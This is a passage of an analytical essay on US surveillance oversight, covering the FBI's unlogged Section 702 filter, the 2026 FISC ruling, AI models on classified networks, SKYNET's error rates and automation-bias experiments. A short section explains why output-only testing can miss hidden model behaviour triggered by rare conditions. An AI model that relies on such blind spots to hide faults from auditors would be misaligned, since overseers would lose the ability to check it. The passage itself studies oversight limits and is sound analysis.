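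The filter had existed for about four years when Congress first required a record of every US-person search term in 2018, and the FBI kept using it for another seven. The case resembles the NSA's phone-records violations, where nobody had applied new rules to an old tool that was still running. This time an overseer found the problem by looking at how people used the system in a field office. The FBI's reports to its auditors could not have revealed it, because they listed only the searches that the system had recorded.

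### Why missing searches make a compliance rate unreliable

According to PCLOB, there is no way to find out how often agents used the filter before 2025. The court's March 2025 opinion noted that the Justice Department had no access to historical data that would show whether those searches followed the rules.

The Brennan Center argues that this undermines both the reported fall in the FBI's searches and its reported compliance. Suppose, for illustration, that the FBI records 1,000 US-person queries and auditors find 13 violations, a compliance rate of 98.7%. Agents also use the filter 500 times to pick out Americans. The true rate is 92.5% if auditors would have objected to 100 of those uses, and 99.1% if they would have objected to none. The published rate is 98.7% either way, and without a log of the filter's use, nobody can tell how far off it is.

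The direction of the error is clearer for the 98.66% figure than for the other official rate. The 98.66% figure includes the requirement for advance approval, and the old filter was in use for about ten of the twelve months it covers. The filter had no approval step, so agents who used it to pick out Americans in that time almost certainly broke the rule, and counting those searches would have lowered the rate. The 99.3% figure covers only the purpose, factual basis and wording of a search. The Justice Department thought most filter searches would probably have passed that test if the original search did, because they were narrower.

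PCLOB considers the risk to privacy minimal for much the same reason. Except in rare cases, the filter retrieved only messages that the first search had already returned, and Ortiz was entitled to read all 4,000 of those. The Justice Department's investigation also found no evidence that agents had used the filter for improper searches, but this is weak reassurance because the FBI had not kept the records that would contain such evidence.

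The board's argument is strong if the harm comes from giving an agent access to more messages. But the court treats US-person queries strictly for a different reason. It wrote in its March 2025 opinion that such queries typically further an interest in "a particular U.S. person" who was not a target of the surveillance. When Ortiz searches for the professor's name, she turns her attention from the foreigner to him, even if she retrieves nothing new.

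A very strict rule could also backfire, because Ortiz may scroll through the 4,000 messages and read the professor's without leaving a record of her interest in him. The Justice Department told PCLOB that it had heard anecdotally of FBI staff reading the data by hand instead of running searches. If so, they may be seeing more messages from people who have nothing to do with the case. Recording each use of the filter seems clearly right, since a log takes none of Ortiz's time. Requiring a lawyer's or supervisor's approval every time she picks an American is harder to justify.

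### PCLOB's 2026 report

In their report, published on 2 April 2026, PCLOB's staff said that the FBI's US-person queries fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The staff concluded that the reforms had improved both privacy and compliance, but cautioned that it was too early for a full assessment.

They also worried that agents had become too reluctant to search. Justice Department officials suggested that the long forms, constant audits and fear of discipline for simple mistakes might be discouraging legitimate queries. Nobody has studied the causes systematically. Until February 2025, agents could also have avoided the forms by using the filter, and there is no way to know how many did. Some of the increase in 2025 may come from filter searches that the FBI had not counted before, but the published totals don't separate them.

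The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* argued that PCLOB's findings left "little doubt" that the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith. It described the filter as a problem the department had recognised and fixed. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, questioned the PCLOB report's independence. He told Nextgov that it was "a BethCLOB report", a reference to Beth Williams, the board's only remaining member.

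The report is more useful than that remark suggests. It explains the filter in detail and acknowledges that the FBI cannot count past uses of the filter, which Brennan's criticism depends on. Its main limitation is that it examines the rules the court approved in 2025, although the court had issued a new ruling on filters two weeks before the report came out.

### The ruling of 17 March 2026

The new ruling is still secret, so the public knows about it only from press accounts, some based on anonymous sources, and from politicians' remarks. The New York Times broke the story on 9 April 2026. According to The American Prospect, the Times had obtained unclassified talking points that the administration sent to members of Congress.

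By these accounts, the judge approved Section 702 collection for another year but objected to filter tools. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) summarises the reasoning as the Times reported it. An analyst who searches for a foreign target and then narrows the results to an American's messages is effectively running a US-person query, so the stricter rules apply. The agencies therefore have to re-engineer their filters. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also relying on the Times, reports that the ruling applies to the FBI, the CIA and the NSA.

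This reasoning may go further than the Justice Department's 2025 decision. The department examined the design of one FBI system and found that its filter ran a new search. If the judge focused on the effect of narrowing the results, a filter that only hides messages already on the screen could count as a query too, but confirming that would require the opinion itself.

The Brennan Center concludes from the press reports that the FBI, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing", was using a similar filter after it shut down the first, and that violations were therefore continuing across three agencies. It may be right, but the agencies may also have honestly believed that their tools only sorted results. The public accounts don't explain how these tools differ from the filter that the FBI rebuilt in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's national security work, told The American Prospect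 that it was unclear how analysts picked out Americans from the lists. Whatever the agencies believed, if their filters left searches unrecorded, their published counts for 2025 are too low.

The Justice Department is appealing, according to one unnamed person cited in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). By early December, no decision on an appeal had become public. The public record also doesn't show whether the agencies have changed the filters or are still using them.

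### The overdue opinion

On 30 April 2026 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked the administration to publish the ruling within 15 days so that it could inform the debate on renewing Section 702. The administration missed that date (Demand Progress, *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). It then missed the 180-day legal deadline on 13 September.

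According to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General in October, calling the delay illegal and demanding an explanation by 6 November, along with the names of the officials responsible. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) also accused the administration of breaking the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, announced on 25 November that it had sued for the opinion the day before. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still listed the opinion as unpublished on 4 December.

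Congress has had more access than the public. One congressman announced in the spring that he had read the opinion, that it raised "serious concerns" about the FBI, and that he would vote against renewal. He could not tell voters what the concerns were, and outside engineers could not check whether the court had understood the tools.

### Where Section 702 stands

Congress extended Section 702 briefly in the spring of 2026, then let it lapse on 12 June. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Collection continues under the certification that the court approved in March. The Brennan Center calculates that the certification runs until 17 March 2027, and companies still have to hand over messages until then.

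In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, is among the members who want to restore it before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes him predicting that a renewal early next year would produce "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups oppose attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, because they want a separate debate and a rule requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

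In 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant for queries failed on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Such a rule would cover only what the law counts as a query, so an agency that classed a filter as sorting could still use it without a warrant. Goitein wants Congress to change the definition to include any search meant to find or open an American's information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". Ortiz would then need to know only that she was looking for the professor's messages, not what the software did when she clicked on his name.

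## What changes when the tool is a learned model

Programmers wrote the rules for the NSA's alert list and the FBI's participants filter, so someone with access to the code could work out exactly what each tool did. Much of the newer analysis software has no such rules.

Suppose Hobbs's phone-ranking tool follows a written rule that counts each night call twice, so that twenty daytime calls and ten night calls give a score of 40. A lawyer who reads the rule knows why any phone number is on the list and can object if the rule is unlawful.

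Suppose engineers replace the rule with a learned model. They collect the records of 50,000 phone numbers that analysts have already investigated and label each number by whether it belonged to a smuggler. The model starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights, and uses them to guess the labels. A training program measures how wrong the guesses are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting model might have several million weights and rank phone numbers better than the old rule did. The engineers know what data they used and how the model performed on cases they held back for testing, but they can't point to a line that deals with night calls, because nobody wrote one.

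The model may also have learned the analysts' habits. If the analysts mostly investigated people who phoned Yemen, most of the smugglers they found will have phoned Yemen, and the model may rank such callers highly even if smuggling is just as common among other people. Nobody can find this bias by reading the model's weights, so someone has to suspect it and test for it.

Some learned models are small enough for a statistician to explain. Large language models, such as those used in chatbots, have billions of weights. Before an agency receives such a model, a company has set most of its weights by training it to predict text. People can still learn about the model's data, settings, tests and known failures, but there may be nobody who knows why it gave a particular answer, no matter how many people are on the access list.

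### What the agencies have said they use

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has published the most figures. Its Maven program uses computer vision to mark objects in imagery for analysts. Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to the agency's director at the time (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*), and more than 30,000 by March 2026, according to its deputy director (Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*). Markham also testified that automated tools for jobs such as spotting changes between images did about 30% of basic analytic work, and that military commands had cut the time needed to find an object by as much as 80% in some cases. A month later, the new director expected the agency's intake of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise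 Posture*). Neither Markham's nor Bredenkamp's written testimony included an error rate.

Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covers a speech in which the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved, which would be a much bigger step than asking a model for a draft. The planned "coworkers" will help analysts draft key judgments and compare their drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but key judgments are a report's main conclusions, and drafting them involves some of that thinking. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that the agency can't wait for a "risk-free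 approach" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

The NSA has said less about what it already does. In September 2026 the head of its cybersecurity directorate said the agency was looking at how AI could sort far more of the data it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He expected AI to greatly shorten work that now takes analysts days or weeks. In April, Axios's *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the NSA was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the model's developer, the AI company Anthropic, which had released it only to selected users. The NSA did not respond to Axios's questions.

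In June 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that a chatbot was in use across the intelligence agencies and they could now run AI applications in their Top Secret clouds (MeriTalk). CIO Dive reported from the same event that her office had also used AI to help review tens of thousands of documents about the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy before releasing them.

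Commercial models are spreading quickly on the most secret networks. By May 2026, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and NGA, had approved AI from eight companies for its secret and most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

### Who can see what

No agency has published a full account of who can inspect its models. The table below shows who probably has access to what when a company's language model runs on an agency's Top Secret network and answers questions using the agency's documents. The entries are inferred from public rules and from how such systems usually work, and access will differ between programmes. "Ask" means that someone can probably get the material but has to know to request it.

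| | Vendor | Agency engineer | Security officer | Analyst | Lawyer | Inspector general | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: company's | Yes | Rarely | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training data: agency's | Rarely | Yes | Its markings | No | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Weights | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No | Ask | No |
| Settings | Some | Yes | Access rules | A few | Ask | Ask | Ask |
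| Prompts and outputs | Rarely | In logs | In logs | Their own | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Uses | In outline | Some | Some | Their own | Those sent for review | Ask | Those in briefings |
| Errors | From its own tests | From agency tests | Leaks | Those they notice | Those reported | Ask | Those reported |

Although the vendor knows the most about how the model came to behave as it does, it knows the least about how the agency uses it. Its engineers may never learn, for example, that analysts are using the model to translate a rare dialect it handles badly. Companies can reduce this gap by sending staff with security clearances to work inside an agency. According to Small Wars Journal, Anthropic is apparently willing to do this at the NSA.

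The agency's engineers control the settings, including standing instructions that the model receives with every question, such as an order to ignore reports more than five years old. An analyst who doesn't know about that order may take a missing report as evidence that nothing happened. The engineers know much less about the company's work on the model. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a major customer of a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate" (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The FBI has had difficulty even finding out which of the products it buys contain AI.

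A security officer's job is to keep information inside its compartment, so the officer may never learn that a model gives authorized users wrong answers. A lawyer reviewing the model has to ask the engineers what data went into it and how the agency obtained that data. If a contractor trained the model, the engineers may not know. An inspector general's right to the agency's records may not cover a company's training data.

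Committees depend mostly on briefings. In public testimony, the NGA officials gave members user numbers and time savings, and Bredenkamp offered to answer questions in a closed session. Members could have asked there how often Maven is wrong, but whether they did is secret.

### An index built from several compartments

Many workplace chatbots look up facts in documents rather than relying on their training. When Hobbs asks about a freighter called the Halcyon, the system searches an index of agency documents, picks the passages that best match her question, and gives them to the language model to write an answer. To respect compartments, the system has to remove any passages Hobbs isn't allowed to read before giving the rest to the model.

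Hobbs has access to intercepts from one port, in which a ship's captain mentions a load of machine parts. In another compartment, an informant in the shipping firm reports that "machine parts" is the firm's code for rifles. The system reports a routine cargo to Hobbs and an arms shipment to a colleague with access to both compartments. An auditor with only Hobbs's access would mark the answer Hobbs received as correct.

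If the index covers ten compartments, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations of access, and the system may answer the same question differently for each. Few of those combinations will match a real employee's access, but an auditor with access to three compartments can try only eight of them. The auditor also can't reliably recognise a leak. If the filter failed and Hobbs's answer mentioned rifles, the auditor wouldn't know whether the model had guessed or had drawn on the informant's report.

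Only someone with access to all ten compartments can test the system fully. Agencies have a good reason to keep such people few, since one of them could spy for another country, as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames did. Agencies can have separate testers check each compartment, which would catch many ordinary faults, but not the ones that appear only when the model combines information from two compartments.

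The filter also relies on correct markings. If an official marks the informant's report too loosely, the system may show it to Hobbs. If the official marks it too strictly, a colleague who should see it won't. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to help manage classification (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). This could make markings more consistent, but one model's error could then determine what another model shows to analysts.

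### Training on classified data

The filter works because the documents stay outside the model. If engineers train the model on the documents instead, this changes its weights, and nobody can remove one compartment's contribution to them each time Hobbs asks a question.

The Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. An accredited data centre would hold a copy of a company's model and train it on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intend to try the method first on unclassified data, including commercial satellite images. According to the report, language models on classified networks have so far used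 secret documents to answer questions but have not been trained on them.

NGA may have started earlier. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said the agency was "starting to train the best industry models on the corpus of NGA reporting". He didn't say whether that reporting was classified, or whether "train" meant changing the models' weights.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, a directive to all the intelligence agencies, has each agency's chief AI officer decide whether a model could reasonably reveal or recreate classified data. If so, every output by default gets the highest classification and the most restrictive markings of all the data the model has been exposed to. If engineers had trained such a model on Hobbs's compartment and nine others, Hobbs normally couldn't read any of its output, even a summary of her own notes. Staff may give a particular output different markings if existing classification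 guidance supports it.

The rule is cautious, but it gives an agency a strong incentive to decide that a model can't reveal anything, because otherwise few people can use it. The officer who decides also has a conflict of interest. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, points out that chief AI officers have to promote AI as well as make sure that it is well tested. Testing can show that a model leaks secrets, but it can't rule that out, because the next prompt might extract one even after a thousand have failed.

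It is unclear how much of the directive still applies. The directive draws on a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024, and President Trump rescinded that memorandum and its "associated guidance" in June 2026.

Training also makes deletion harder. When the NSA found faults in its call records in 2018, it could delete them all. If it had trained a model on those records, their influence would have remained in the weights, and the reliable way to remove it would have been to retrain the model without them.

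### Answers that arrive without their sources

FBI agents who received tips from the President's Surveillance Program had to act on phone numbers without knowing where they came from. A language model can leave far more readers unaware of where their information came from, and its fluent summaries make missing information harder to notice than a bare phone number did.

Suppose the agency lets Hobbs see the conclusion that the Halcyon is carrying rifles, but not the informant's report behind it. She puts the conclusion in her own paper. At another agency, a different tool summarises the same report for an analyst, who also writes it up without naming the source. A White House official now has two papers that appear to confirm each other, although both depend on one informant who may be lying. This can happen without AI, but then officers who know the source can warn their colleagues. When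 a model handles the report, the system's log may be the only record connecting the two papers.

A system that searches documents can record which passages it used. When a model answers from what it learned in training, there may be no single document to cite, because thousands of reports influenced its weights. In its directive, ODNI asks agencies to keep outputs traceable to the data behind them "to the maximum extent practicable". Because of that qualifier, the directive requires much more traceability from search systems than from models that answer from training.

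The directive also instructs agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the intelligence they receive. Agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. Readers of the most closely held reports are therefore the most likely to receive a model's work without knowing it. ODNI has since issued updated guidance on keeping analysis rigorous when AI contributes to it.

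### Updates that leave the screen unchanged

When the FBI's 2020 software update broke automatic deletion with no sign on the screen, an engineer could compare the old code with the new and find the mistake. Comparing two versions of a learned model mostly produces a list of changed weights, which doesn't show what the new version will do differently.

Suppose Hobbs uses a model to flag suspicious cargoes. In a test on 100 known arms shipments, the old version finds 80 and the new one 84, so the agency installs the new version. The old version mostly missed rifles on fishing boats, and Hobbs had learned to check those boats herself. The new one finds those rifles but misses more weapons in shipping containers. Neither the overall score nor her screen shows this change, so Hobbs still spends her mornings checking fishing boats instead of containers.

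An agency can also replace a model with another company's, which is a much larger change than an update. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Defense Department was about to finish moving its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies. If an agency keeps the same interface, analysts could be switched to another company's model without seeing any difference. Having several suppliers protects an agency from depending on one, but what analysts have learned about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next.

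A tool can also get worse while the model stays the same. If smugglers switch messaging apps, a model trained on their old habits will miss more of them. Engineers call this drift. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI, listed it among her concerns in 2025, along with the difficulty of explaining what a tool has done (CIO Dive).

The public rules on updates focus more on informing the agency than its users. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. ODNI's directive requires continuing or periodic tests for unexpected changes in performance. It also requires 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade a function of the intelligence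 agencies. That notice goes to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who may share it with counterparts at each agency, but Hobbs would hear about it only if someone passed it on.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has made the fullest argument that secrecy and AI are worse together than apart. She calls the combination a "double black box". She develops the argument in her 2025 book of that name and summarises it in an essay for Just Security.

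1. Classification hides most national security decisions from the public, which has to rely on committees, judges, government lawyers and inspectors general to check them.
2. These officials already struggle, because Congress has few expert staff and courts usually defer to the executive branch.
3. Users of an AI system, and often its programmers, can't see how it reached a recommendation.
4. To check a decision, an official has to find out what it was based on, whether that basis was lawful, and who is responsible for any mistake. A system that can't show its reasoning makes all of this harder.

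She concludes that as agencies use more AI in secret, the officials who stand in for the public will find it increasingly hard to hold the executive branch to the law, and that even the people making the decisions won't fully understand their own decisions.

*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, applies this to particular overseers. A lawyer may be unable to tell whether a contractor trained a model on data that the government needed a warrant to collect. Engineers gain power and lawyers lose it, because engineers decide which results a model should favour. Responsibility is also harder to assign when the company, the engineers who adapted the model and the official who relied on it can each blame the others. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability" because secrecy already makes it hard to find out who did what.

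Deeks's claim about secrecy is well supported by the history of the President's Surveillance Program, but the evidence about opacity is weaker. She notes that officials once misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the FISC, and she expects such errors to become common with neural networks, the type of learned model behind most current AI. But the tools that the NSA misdescribed were ordinary software, and a correct answer to a simple question would have exposed the problem with the alert list. An overseer can still ask what data a learned model searches and who uses it, and can get an answer without understanding how the model works internally.

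Opacity matters more when the law depends on the reason for choosing a person, as it did under the phone-records orders, which did not allow Americans to be suspected solely for protected speech. A lawyer can check an analyst's written reason against that rule, but a model's score of 0.91 comes with no stated reason. A language model can write an explanation on request, but that explanation is another output and may not match the calculation that produced the score.

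The best reply to Deeks is that human analysts are opaque too, and that software can keep far better records than they did. An analyst may have forgotten why she picked a name, or may write a tidier reason than the real one. A system can log every question, every document it retrieved, the version of the model and the full answer. An auditor can then rerun the same decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a person. If the auditor removes every mention of attending a mosque from 1,000 old cases and 200 people drop off the list of suspects, religious practice was affecting the results, and the auditor can establish this without interpreting the model's weights.

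This reply is persuasive about what software can do, but agencies still have to build the logs and let someone use them. The FBI's participants filter ran for a decade without recording the names that agents selected. Rerunning an old decision requires the old version of the model and the documents as they stood at the time. The auditor also needs access to every compartment whose passages appear in the log.

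Overseers outside the agencies also struggle to know what to ask for. Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, doubts that Congress can simply copy the rules that make presidents report covert actions. Those rules suit separate, identifiable events, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results. Patel also questions Deeks's expectation that the FISC would demand a system's training data and error rates before approving surveillance that relies on it. She is more hopeful about disclosure, because the government has managed to publish FISC opinions about programmes it once kept entirely secret.

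ODNI's directive provides for some of the records that the reply to Deeks depends on. Agencies must make their AI auditable and audit it periodically, and their own staff must be able to verify the results. Agencies must also enter each model in a central register that people across the intelligence agencies can search. But they may list a model in a separate register if its entry is exempt from the normal rules on discovery, so an inspector could read the whole central register without learning that the most closely held models exist.

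## What a user who sees only outputs can detect

Hobbs sees her tool's answers and sometimes learns whether one was right. She will never read its entry in a register or search its logs. She can still catch some faults, but others leave no sign on her screen, however careful she is.

### Faults that show and faults that don't

Hobbs will notice if a translation tool turns a shipping invoice into a love letter. She can also catch a false lead, such as a taxi dispatcher's number, if she has another way to check it. With the other faults in the table, each answer can look normal.

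| Fault | What Hobbs sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd answer | The absurdity | Reading the answer |
| False lead | A plausible lead that comes to nothing | Checking it against another source |
| Missed case | Nothing | Running the tool on cases that someone has already solved |
| Forbidden data source | An ordinary answer, perhaps a very good one | A record of where the data came from |
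| Slow drift | Answers much like last month's | Repeating the same test every few months |
| Skew across groups | Answers that each look reasonable | Comparing error rates between groups, or changing one detail and asking again |
| Fault that appears only in rare conditions | Normal answers until the conditions occur | Testing those conditions on purpose, or pooling reports from many users |

A forbidden data source is especially hard for a user to detect because it may improve the answers. If engineers add call records that the agency had no right to collect, the tool will probably find more smugglers, and Hobbs will prefer it to the lawful version. The FBI agents who unknowingly searched Section 702 data also had no reason to complain about their results.

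A missed case is sometimes discovered later, for example when customs officers open a container that the tool had passed as harmless. Hobbs then knows about one miss, but she can't tell whether it was the only one that year or one of forty, and smugglers who aren't caught are left out of the count.

Professional testers, like users, can miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions. Two translation models might behave identically, except that one drops the word "not" from messages that mix two particular dialects. If one message in 10,000 mixes them, a tester who tries 1,000 random messages has about a 90% chance of seeing no such message, and would then have no evidence about which model is which.

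*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that no analysis of the outputs can push the worst-case error in the estimated risk below a fixed multiple of the chance that every test misses the hidden behaviour. If each of m tests has a chance ε of triggering the behaviour, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − ε)^m. In the dialect example, the tester would need about 30,000 random messages to cut the chance of missing the fault to 5%. A tester who already suspects the dialects can find the fault in a minute by writing a few messages that mix them, but to suspect them, the tester needs a hint from someone who knows the training data.

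### Checking a hundred flags

Missed cases are the most harmful of these faults for an agency that looks for rare targets, and a user who sees only outputs can learn little about them.

Suppose a tool searches 10 million phone records for 100 that belong to smugglers. It finds half of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other records. Because 0.1% of nearly 10 million is about 10,000, Hobbs gets a list of 50 smugglers' records and about 10,000 others, so about 0.5% of the flags are right.

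Hobbs has time to check 100 of them. Each has a 99.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all 100 are wrong is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. Suppose an update makes the tool worse, so that it finds only a quarter of the smugglers. The list then has 25 smugglers and still about 10,000 others, and the chance that she finds nothing rises to 78%. She can hardly tell the two versions apart. If she first thought them equally likely, finding nothing should raise her probability that she has the worse one to only 56%.

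Checking more flags helps, but slowly. If she checked 1,000, she would expect to find about five smugglers with the better version and two or three with the worse. If she guessed the version from that count, she would still be wrong about a quarter of the time. Even if she checked the whole list and found 25 smugglers, she couldn't tell whether there had been 50 in total or 100, because the ones the tool missed aren't on the list.

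A much better test is to give Hobbs the records of 40 known smugglers that the engineers kept out of the training data. The better version of the tool should flag about 20 of them and the worse about 10, so she would pick the right version roughly 95% of the time. The result is limited because smugglers the agency has already caught may be easier to find than the rest. Even so, 40 solved cases are more useful to her than 1,000 flags, but she can't assemble them herself unless she knows what the engineers trained the tool on.

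A decline in quality is easier to detect when right answers are common. If the share of good translations falls from 90 in every 100 to 75, checking a sample of 100 will usually reveal the drop.

### SKYNET's error rates

Few agencies' error rates for a tool like this have become public. The NSA's did in 2015, when The Intercept published the agency's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that Snowden had copied. The NSA was looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It knew which phones a few of them used and wanted to find other people in Pakistan who used their phones in a similar way, even if they had never called a known suspect.

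The software calculated 80 features for each phone from records of its calls and movements. A random forest, a learned model that combines the votes of many decision trees, then scored about 55 million phones. A second set of slides, also titled *SKYNET*, lists behaviour that interested the NSA, such as receiving calls without making any, swapping SIM cards, switching the phone off often and returning to particular places.

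To test the method, the team used seven phones that belonged to known couriers. They hid one, trained the model on the other six and a set of random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the model scored the hidden one. They repeated this for each of the seven. They also assumed that 100,000 random phones belonged to innocent people, which is reasonable because couriers are rare.

The model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones when its cut-off was set so that it missed half the couriers. A simpler method, which compared each phone with the couriers' average, had flagged 20%. The team then took more phones from NSA reports that contained the word "courier", kept those with "interesting" travel patterns, and added them to the training data. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

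Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 people. At the improved rate, the figure is 4,400. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many couriers there were, but if there were 100 and the model found 50, about 1% of the flags at the improved rate would have been right.

Those rates are also less certain than they look. Finding half of seven couriers means finding three or four. If the model found four, a 95% confidence interval for the share it would find among all couriers runs from about 25% to 84%. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% means eight phones out of 100,000, and another random sample could easily have produced five or twelve. Across the country, that range is about 2,750 to 6,600 false alarms.

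A worse problem may be that the same random phones were used for both training and testing. The slides mention 100,000 random phones in connection with each, but don't specify whether they were the same phones. If they were, the model had already been trained to classify them as innocent, and the real false-alarm rate would be higher. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the statistician Patrick Ball, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the model. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that such a small training set risked over-optimistic results.

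The team also measured how near the top of the ranking the hidden couriers came, using an average that equals 1 if every courier comes first. According to NSA figures, this average fell from about 1/10 to 1/14 after the team added the new phones to the training data. With seven couriers, the drop may be chance, but a reader who saw only the false-alarm rate would have thought the second model better in every way.

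The NSA also tried the model on real data. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 belonged to people it was already targeting, when chance alone would have produced fewer than one. This is good evidence that the ranking wasn't random, but weaker evidence that the model found couriers, because the agency targets people for many reasons. Some of the training phones also came from the agency's own reports, so part of the overlap may have resulted from how the training data was chosen.

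The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and spent his career reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda, according to The Intercept (2015). The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera. He told The Intercept that he had never belonged to al-Qaeda. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2015) relayed the outlet's view that the NSA's evidence seemed to reflect a reporter's ordinary contact with sources.

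The NSA may have had other grounds for the label, which remain secret. But if Zaidan was a false lead, any user could have checked, since his job was printed on the slide. The team presented him among its findings anyway. A reporter who meets militants travels much like a courier, and people who already believe he is a militant will see the high score as a success.

The slides don't support the claim in Privacy International's title that the system may have led to thousands of deaths. They describe an experiment in finding couriers and don't mention strikes. SC Magazine said the claim was probably untrue, and Popular Science pointed out that nobody knew whether the NSA had later improved the method or dropped it.

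An outsider who has read the slides can judge SKYNET better than a cleared analyst who received only its top 500 numbers. Of these criticisms, the analyst could have made only the one about Zaidan. For the others, she would have needed to know the number of couriers, where the training phones came from and how the test was designed.

### Who accepts a machine's advice

Catching a visible fault also depends on whether the user is willing to overrule the tool. Psychologists call relying too much on a machine "automation bias" and unreasonably rejecting its advice "algorithm aversion."

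*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received an opinion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether each opinion was right or wrong.

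People who knew least about AI switched their answers about 20% of the time after its advice. The rate rose to 25% among people with a middling background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. People therefore seem to defer more to AI when they know a little about it, but less once they know more. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong switched over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those with perfect scores. A switch wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The study also measured knowledge of AI in general, not of the system giving the advice.

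Analysts have more training than the public, so a later experiment is closer to Hobbs's position. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

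Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets did much better, though the surveys took place three years apart and the cadets' training may not be the reason.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure appears to include people who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it.

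Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The civilians in this comparison responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response seems sensible, and it suggests that trained users will act on information about a tool's testing if they get it. But the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, and the cadets couldn't check it. Users will defer more to a tool that their agency calls well tested, whether or not it is reliable.

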